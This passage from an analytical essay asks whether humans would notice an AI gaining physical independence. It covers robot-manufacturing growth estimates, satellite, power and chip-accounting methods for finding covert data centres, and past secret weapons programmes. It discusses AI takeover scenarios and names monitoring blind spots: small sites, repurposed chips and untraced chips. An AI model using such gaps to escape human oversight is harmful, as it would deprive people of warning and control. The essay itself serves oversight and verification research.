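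The conversion took less than six months, but full output will come at least 17 months after the last car. Lee's doubts about hands and durability look well founded, at least for this design. The supply of gears may also limit production. If an Optimus needs as many large reducers as the simple robot in Epoch's calculation, this line at full speed would use twice the world's present supply.

### If the robots build the next robots

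Epoch's estimates don't account for the possibility that robots could make more robots, which is what worries people most. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by the research group Forethought, examines this possibility and predicts that growth would pass through three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them as they work, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that output would double as individual workers became more productive, triple as firms were run better, and double again as office workers moved into manual jobs. Together these make a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down to about ten. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI becomes capable enough.

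The tenfold gain looks optimistic. Its largest factor comes from the gap between the best firms and the average, and some of that gap must be due to better machines and locations, which advice can't supply. But even a threefold gain would matter, because it would help the people building the first robot factories.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories, machines and robots can make more of all three, though no single robot copies itself. Forethought estimates in two ways how long such a network would take to double for the first time. Both estimates assume present-day machinery and plentiful AI to run it.

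The first calculation estimates how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so replacing those buildings and equipment would take about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1). Forethought thinks that very capable AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The real figure is probably longer, because the calculation assumes that all manufacturing, including food factories, could make machines.

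The second asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night (three times the hours) and is twice as productive would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years, or about five months.

But that price assumes the factory space already exists. If the number of robots doubled every five months, owners would have to build new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into each robot. The result is again about a year or less, although Forethought trusts this method less than the first.

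The two methods agree on a year, but this is less convincing because both rely on a guess about how much AI would help. Forethought's wording also varies, from roughly a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. In the third stage, very small machines would build things from tiny parts, and the doubling time might fall to days or weeks. The evidence for that limit is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so a complex self-copying system with a brain can in principle multiply that fast. However, rats eat food that other organisms have already put together, while a robot factory has to start from ore.

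In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader made the related objection that robot factories need energy and raw materials, and that prices for both would shoot up as soon as demand did. Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resource limits in their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* These limits seem more likely to slow the later doublings than the first few, when robots would still be a small part of the economy.

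### A billion robots from car plants

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, arrives at the largest number by weighing cars. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with the 90 million cars the world makes each year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they come to 135 billion kilograms. If car plants switched to 80-kilogram robots and lost half their efficiency in the process, they could make

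135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

or about a billion in round numbers, perhaps within five years. Todd thinks people would buy them, because a robot might eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run.

Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. On Epoch's figures, a billion simple humanoids would need 6 billion planetary gearboxes a year, 2,000 times the present output. Todd notes that another component might be the bottleneck and asks readers who know about manufacturing for help. Without the car plants, Todd calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI might make growth 2 to 10 times faster than in the past.

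### Counting the doublings

A single example makes it easier to compare these estimates. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year, the 2025 figure, to 10 million takes

log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| 12 months | About 9 years |
| 6 months | 4.6 years |
| 3 months | 2.3 years |

The first row uses Forethought's starting estimate for robots that build robots, and the second uses the humanoid trend of the past few years. The first is slower, though more futuristic, because Forethought's estimate requires the robots' side of the economy to reproduce its own buildings, gears and electricity as well as the robots. Today's robot makers get these from a huge existing economy.

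The starting doubling time matters less if growth speeds up. If the first doublings take 12 months each and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the nine complete doublings take 36 + 18 + 9 = 63 months, and the whole build-up takes a little over five years. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, the build-up would take only two years, but the ninth doubling would last about a day and a half, which no known factory could manage. If the rate doubled after every five doublings, the build-up would take about seven years.

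The number of robots an AI would need to stop depending on people is much less certain than any of these growth rates. Ten million a year is a convenient figure for comparison, but nobody has shown that it marks a threshold. If Cotra's few thousand helpers were enough, an AI might reach the threshold several doublings sooner. If each doubling takes six months, three fewer doublings would shorten the warning by a year and a half.

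### What outsiders can already see

A build-up on this scale would be almost impossible to miss. Several groups already track the main signs of it, mostly for profit. The last column of the table is partly inferred.

| Signal | Who already has it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements and permits | City governments, investors | Months before production |
| Construction sites | Satellite companies, drone hobbyists, neighbours | Six months to two years or more before production |
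| Power connections | Electricity companies | Before the plant opens |
| Orders for gears, screws and motors | Component makers | Before assembly |
| Hiring | Job sites, employment offices | While the plant is going up |
| Shipments and exports | Market researchers, customs offices | After production |
| Company accounts | Investors, financial regulators | After production |

Tesla's second Optimus plant, in Texas, shows how much a single observer can find out. Joe Tegtmeyer, who posts drone videos on the social network X, filmed the site in September. Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reports that most of the main steel frame was standing in his footage, and that construction had begun at the end of March. According to JRJ's *曝特斯拉得州 Optimus 机器人工厂主结构接近完工，投产仍需时日* (2026), Tegtmeyer expects production to begin late in 2027 and says the target is 10 million robots a year. Anyone with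 an internet connection could therefore see the world's largest planned robot factory being built more than a year before its expected start of production.

Faster growth would make construction easier to notice. If a factory takes eight months to build and all growth comes from new factories, doubling output every 12 months requires about 0.6 factories under construction for each one running. Doubling output every three months requires more than five.

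Orders for reducer gears could give an earlier sign than finished robots, because assemblers need the gears first and supply would have to grow at least tenfold to support 5 million humanoids a year. But Denain and Rivière found so little public data on several components that their production figures are probably too low. Trade data may not help much either, because suppliers, assemblers and customers often work in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters, so many of the gears never cross a border.

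Even the count of finished robots is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000. The highest count is about twice the lowest. At the current pace, the count doubles in about six months, so the experts disagree by about six months on how far the industry has got.

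The larger difficulty, as with giant data centres, is that all these signals are already rising for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them shows whether the AI that will one day control the robots is trustworthy. The first observable signal of a robot workforce has already appeared, and people were right not to treat it as an alarm. If customers want the robots and cities want the jobs, people will see faster growth as a success.

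The work robots do is more informative than their number. According to IDC, more than 85% of the humanoids in its market review went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours, none of which an AI needs to keep running. Counterpoint Research put the share in manufacturing at 13% and the share in warehouses and logistics at 5% for the first half of 2026, both higher than before. A rising share in power stations, mines and chip plants would be more direct evidence of whether AI still depends on people.

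Lee would watch the number of humanoids, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper, specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If so, robots could multiply for years while people remained essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation, and wants someone to work out how many people the whole chain that produces AI, from mines to data centres, still needs. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. A government that wanted a better estimate could start by asking chip makers and power companies how many people they employ and what those people do.

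## Would the building of a secret data centre or chip plant be seen?

An AI needs computers to think, even if it doesn't need robots. Somebody has to make the chips, put up a building, install cooling and bring in enough power for a small city. Like building robot factories, this work takes time and leaves traces.

A *covert data centre* is a large computing site hidden from people entitled to know about it. Hardly anyone is entitled to know now, because no treaty requires countries to declare their AI chips. So researchers mostly imagine a future agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, and ask whether either government could catch the other cheating. Many signs of such cheating would also appear if an AI and its human allies set up Karnofsky's "AI headquarters".

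### Chip plants take years

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that a plant for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for the next few years.

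A chip plant takes years to build even when nobody is hiding it. TSMC had decades of experience and the American government's support, but its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years to get from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The first observable sign of a secret plant could come before construction, when the owner orders machines that only one company makes.

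Huawei's progress suggests that determination does little to shorten the time needed to build up chip production. Epoch AI estimates that even if the company had ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

So a new and secret source of chips would give the longest warning. But there would be no such warning if chips made openly at known plants ended up with the wrong owner. The warning may also get shorter. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert plants to become feasible, although a plant would still be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

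### Data centres take months to years

The largest data centre in operation is Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI division runs in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2026 it had about 770,000 AI chips, which needed nearly 1 gigawatt of power, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). Meta has designed a larger site, Hyperion in Louisiana, for 5 gigawatts and plans to finish the first 2 gigawatts by 2030, Quartz (2026) reports.

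According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the sites that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Smaller ones can be faster. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that the first Colossus took just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive. Moving into an existing factory helped the company save time.

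Berg and Ho expected power to be harder to speed up than the computers, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but they thought a government in a hurry could be much faster. SpaceX, a private company, began installing trailer-mounted gas turbines for Colossus 2 in late 2025. By August 2026 it had 69, with a total capacity of almost 1.8 gigawatts. Five years was evidently much longer than the physical minimum, at least for an owner willing to use temporary generators.

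Speed also decides how much a secret site would be worth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will grow in two years by a factor of

2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11.

If someone secretly built a site to match today's largest and took two years, it would be about a tenth the size of the largest site by the time it was finished. To keep up with the open projects, a covert builder would have to plan a site much bigger than any that exists now, and its size would make it easy to see.

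### Satellite photographs and heat

Satellite images can already track construction from month to month. For large American sites, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing, the first sign of live power, and the moment the whole site reaches 1 gigawatt. Coarse images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and sharp ones only occasionally. Unless there is better evidence, Epoch assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. On that assumption, an analyst who missed all the construction before the roof was finished would still have about five months' warning before the computers came on.

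By September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. One is in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit). Epoch based this estimate partly on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but a site's true cooling capacity can be half or twice what Epoch's model gives.

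These successes are better evidence that outsiders can measure a known site than that they can find a secret one. Epoch AI finds sites mostly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, then studies images of them. Nobody would announce a covert data centre, so a government would have to search the images without knowing where to look.

Koopmanschap and Barten think such a search would work for sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, and would be much less reliable below that. Their figure is based on a single image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, who also wrote the two-year takeover story. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They do not rule out that a determined state could hide a site of up to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one that large would be difficult.

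Infrared images can supplement photographs by helping to show whether a finished building is in use, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Infrared satellites are already in orbit. But many other buildings are also warm, and heat doesn't show what the computers are calculating.

Gauld and colleagues tried a more unusual signal, air pollution. They used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour, and averaged its readings over two-week periods. A plume from the Colossus 2 power plant first stood out in December 2025, soon after the turbines started. From March 2026, emissions averaged about 19 times what regulators had expected when they issued a permit for 41 cleaner, permanent turbines. At the permitted level, the team would have detected nothing. They also knew where the plant was and had clean readings from before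 it opened, and it would be harder to use the same method to find an unknown plant.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that methods that don't need a country's permission can show the broad shape of its activities, such as how much it is investing in computers and power, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing.

### Power records

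An electricity company learns about a large data centre before it opens, because the owner has to ask for a connection. Once the site is running, its power use also stands out because it stays high and steady day and night, whereas offices and shops use much less at night.

The method needs no new technology because the records already exist, but it does need the electricity company's cooperation. A government can demand the records from companies at home, while a rival government would have to get them by treaty or by spying. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern of electricity use, so they would cause false alarms. Grid records are also incomplete for a site that generates its own power, as Colossus 2 partly does. In that case there was other evidence, because Mississippi's environmental regulator has a public list of the turbines and the date each one arrived.

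### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put most of the effort into tracking chips and less into looking for buildings. Chips come through a narrow supply chain and are closer to what an agreement would be meant to control. Advances in *distributed training*, in which several data centres train one AI model together, also make a single giant building a less dependable sign.

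Supplier and customs records are the natural starting point because they can show who bought chips, when and how many, and companies and governments already keep them for tax, trade and export control. But the first buyer isn't always the final user. Smuggled chips can't be traced through these records, and an ordinary resale can also hide who ends up with the chips.

*Chip accounting* compares the number of chips made with the number whose owners or locations are known. Whatever is left over is a rough upper limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, in which the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. That leaves

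20.2 − 15.7 = 4.5 million.

About 1.1 million of these are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced, or about 5% of the total. Those chips are probably scattered among many harmless owners, but a million is in the same range as the number in the world's largest data centre.

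Public counts of AI chips also start from uncertain totals. Exact sales figures are often unavailable, so Epoch works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips without better information, and expresses hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. Under an agreement, inspectors could see the manufacturers' books, which should considerably reduce the number of chips unaccounted for.

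A chip might eventually report its own location, for example based on how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart think this probably requires more secure chips than those now in use, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspections of declared data centres need no new technology and could begin at once if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. But a government can later withdraw access, as Iran has done. Inspecting declared sites also wouldn't directly reveal undeclared ones, though it would reduce the number of chips that could be in them.

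*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They regard satellite images and public information as less robust additions to these layers.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
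|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions common, full version needs research | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Needs research and installation | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
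| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Ready in simple form | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors would also help inspectors account for the work done inside a known data centre. Its operator would declare which jobs the chips had run, and a trusted computer would repeat samples of them. Inspectors would then check that the declared jobs added up to the site's full capacity, since any large gap would mean undeclared work.

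Human sources matter most for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblowers and intelligence among the ways to find unknown sites, and see hardware checks as ways to supervise known ones. A gigawatt site needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. A smaller site employs fewer people, so it is less likely to be reported as well as harder to see.

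It is uncertain how soon these methods could work. Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps after only a few. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years. Until then, governments could confirm that a data centre exists well before they could confirm what it is for.

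### Chips that are already running

An owner who puts installed chips to a new use, as in Karnofsky's scenario, has nothing to build, so outsiders may get little or no warning. The stock of such chips is large and growing. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s. Berg and Ho calculate that if the United States brought its existing AI computing under one organisation, the largest project would have four to five times as much as before. Satellite images would show no new buildings. Rival governments might notice the contracts or the politics, but those signs could come only weeks ahead, or not at all if the owner already controlled the machines.

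The time between the change of use and a violation depends on what an agreement forbids. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training an AI beyond a certain number of arithmetic operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40% of that in practice. It performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so it would pass the lowest limit in

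10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. The highest limit would take about 290 days. Breaking a limit isn't a catastrophe, so the point of no return would come later, but nobody knows how much later. With the low limit, even weekly inspections could find the violation only after it had happened.

Each new data centre therefore adds to the stock of computing power that someone could later misuse without building anything. Tom Davidson of Forethought called this kind of stock "dry tinder" when criticising the most detailed published plan for an AI agreement.

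### Would a large covert project be found soon?

That plan is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that each side can audit.

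Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains its reasoning about cheating in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5% of the chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, and the agreement should have served its purpose by then.

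If that is right, the window for detecting a covert project lasts ten years or more and stays open after its computers are switched on. That is far longer than any other window for detecting hidden computing. Inspectors could take several of those years to find the site and still give useful warning.

The estimate behind the 1.5% is a wide range. The supporting analysis, quoted in a reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China competently diverts chips for a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently too. Under those assumptions, China ends up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, so the analysis leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

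The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project. The share is tiny only because the scenario's world has so many chips, well over 100 million H100-equivalents if the median is to fit inside the range. By today's standards the hidden project would be enormous. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have roughly

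81,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The median covert project would have more computing power than the largest data centre now in existence.

Whether the hidden chips would be dangerous depends on how much a project can do with better algorithms instead of more chips. The reader who quoted the analysis objected that one human brain may need only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly one H100, so the hidden chips should be enough to simulate a great many fast-thinking researchers. Karnofsky assumes even less computation, 10¹⁴ operations per second for each AI worker. At that rate, 1.5 million H100s could run 15 million workers, if the project already had an AI that capable.

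The plan's defenders replied that algorithms leak to covert projects but computing power doesn't. The plan therefore lets open projects grow mainly by adding chips, and tightly restricts research on algorithms. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The plan has no complete answer, though the ten-year window depends on one. Alexander accepts that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that verification without trust becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware.

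Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe the uncertainty as substantial. They also see merit in a version of the plan that limits chips more and algorithms less, which would be easier to enforce and would address Davidson's worry about dry tinder. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider hidden sites the part of any agreement most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

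Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that finding something would settle much. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them. A sign of danger from AI would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. The critic also objects that the monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI.

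The reply in defence of the scenario was that even a loose deal would be much better than the present situation, and that governments would have to handle disputes case by case. The scenario's own estimate allows for a long period in which one government has reason to be suspicious but no unambiguous evidence. Satellite images, missing chips and a nervous employee might each add to the suspicion years before anyone could prove what was inside the building.

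## Have past secret programmes been detected in time?

Governments have had to judge suspicious buildings from the outside before. Since the 1970s, several states and one religious group have run secret weapons programmes, and unknown producers have made an industrial gas that the world had agreed to ban. None of these cases involved AI, but the work was physical and much of it was large, so the dates show how long outsiders can take to notice this kind of activity. The relevant date for warning is when outsiders understood what a project was for, which was often years after the first sign of it.

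### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. The facilities they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne (1992), a former member of the agency's team, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

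Iraq's secret nuclear programme was worth $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, according to Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). One of its main routes to bomb material used calutrons, machines that separate uranium with very large magnets, and it was also working on centrifuges. The United States had built calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them for a better method. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had discounted the idea that Iraq would use such slow machines, and most experts thought it was relying on centrifuges.

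Iraq's interest in calutrons may have been visible 12 years before the world learned of the plants. Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that Iraqi engineers revealed this interest in early 1979, when they repeatedly approached a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Several people at CERN angrily rejected Gsponer's wider claims about military interest in the laboratory.

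Iraq's nuclear programme stopped before outsiders understood it. A US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991 because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. An Iraqi engineer defected and revealed that large parts of the nuclear project had survived the bombing. In May, inspectors visited Tarmiya, a site that Iraq described as a transformer factory. They noticed that it had needed a huge electricity supply and contained many identical electrical cabinets, neither of which fitted that description.

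Just after the inspectors left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. The discs were calutron magnets. During the next inspection, guards held the team at the front gate of a military camp while two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted it had been enriching uranium. Inspectors began destroying the equipment that October and had finished most of the work by November 1992, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

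Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18–30 months from having enough material for a bomb. It ran out of time because it started a war over something else. Before the war, American intelligence knew that Iraq wanted a bomb and thought a crash programme might produce a single crude device within a year, but it missed most of the industry that Iraq was building to make more. Planners of the bombing campaign also passed over a site at Furat, where Iraq made centrifuges, because they took it for "a general industrial facility", according to a Pentagon spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991).

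### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz around 2000. The public first heard of it in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in the United States. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reports that the group cited sources inside the Iranian government and called the site a nuclear fuel production plant. The group's representative also claimed the project was disguised as an effort to stop the spread of deserts, according to the Wisconsin Project (2003), an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes.

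The exiles had correctly identified the site but were wrong about its purpose. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, studied commercial satellite images of the buildings. Its report *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* correctly judged that the site was unlikely to be a fuel plant and was more probably a centrifuge enrichment plant.

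The exiles probably weren't the first to find the site either. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis writes that American analysts suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz by late 2001, because satellites had photographed the digging and intelligence agencies had information on Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates. Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong. He also cites a book reporting that American intelligence had an informant inside the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold to Iran. American officials didn't want to explain how they knew about the site, so people went on believing that the exiles had found it.

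Iran's case is one of the better results in the record. When the IAEA's director visited in February 2003, a pilot plant was nearly ready to run. It had just over 100 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association, and Iran planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year. A much larger plant on the same site, for more than 50,000 centrifuges, wasn't due to receive any until 2005. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and it resumed in 2006. Outsiders therefore obtained a pause of roughly two years, about two years after they first suspected the plant.

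Iran's second secret enrichment plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been hiding it. A senior American official told reporters that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it knew that US intelligence had found it. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this and reports that American intelligence didn't know why Iran had disclosed it. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier work at the site.

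Outsiders knew about Fordow more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there, around the end of 2011. Other governments responded with sanctions and talks, but Iran still finished the plant. It stopped enriching there only when the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, four years after it had started.

American officials later said that Syria began building its reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, in 2001. By 2006 their analysts had seen a large building in satellite images but could only guess at its purpose. In the spring of 2007 they obtained photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor under construction. Israeli agents had reportedly copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the reactor that September, when American officials believed it was close to operating. IAEA inspectors first visited the site the following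 year, after Syria had cleared away the remains.

Satellite images had shown the building at Al Kibar in Syria, but not what it was for. One set of photographs taken inside showed that it was a nuclear reactor, and Israel bombed it within months. Few governments would bomb another country on that evidence, so Al Kibar is a poor guide to how quickly states usually respond.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors. Around 1973 the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and secretly did much of the research for a vast weapons programme.

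In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that believable for years. President Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. He described a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and was far bigger than Western intelligence had imagined. Britain and the United States raised this privately with the Soviet leadership, and in 1992 Yeltsin ordered the work to stop. It is still disputed whether all of it did.

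Outsiders took about 16 years to understand Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, including ten years after an accident that killed dozens of people. Nobody received a warning before the weapons existed. The world avoided a biological war because Soviet leaders never chose to start one, not because monitoring prevented it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, began trying to acquire weapons around 1990. In the summer of 1993, people living near its building in eastern Tokyo complained to the authorities about foul smells. In June 1994 the group killed seven people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, and police at first suspected a local man who had called for help. Later that summer, villagers near the group's compound by Mount Fuji also complained to the authorities about foul smells.

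Investigators then searched suppliers' sales records and found purchases by companies tied to Aum. In November 1994, tests on soil from near the compound showed traces of nerve agent, and on 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported the result. The police were wary of moving against a registered religion and took time to prepare, planning their main raid for 22 March. On 20 March, members of the group released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

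The police had four months between the soil tests and the subway attack, two days less than they needed. They had enough evidence to act sooner. Neighbours had complained of a smell 20 months before the attack, but a smell has many possible causes, and nobody connected the complaints with the suppliers' records until people had died in Matsumoto.

### The gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 was once common in refrigeration and insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so the parties to a treaty called the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, but its concentration in the air should keep falling as they empty.

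Stations in remote places measure the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 2012 this concentration fell only about half as fast as in the previous decade. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases, and weather models linked those samples to eastern Asia.

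From these clues they estimated that the world was emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more of the gas than before, give or take 5,000. Old foam was unlikely to be leaking that much faster, so they concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. They were cautious about the size of the increase because changes in how air moves between layers of the atmosphere might explain up to half of the slowdown in the gas's decline. The paper appeared in May 2018, about five years after the rise began.

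Finding the source took another year. Soon after the paper came out, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, investigated China's foam industry and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published an independent check using stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to catch plumes from the mainland. They used weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. They explain in Dialogue Earth that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than before, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Two years later researchers still hadn't found the source of the rest.

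China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The authorities inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and demolitions, but found very little of the banned substances compared with what the air measurements implied, according to idw, a German science news service.

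Still, the emissions stopped rising and then dropped. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, calculated that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, back to about the level of 2008–2012. They think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found the same return to earlier levels in that region. Nobody could have told from the factory inspections alone whether the crackdown had worked.

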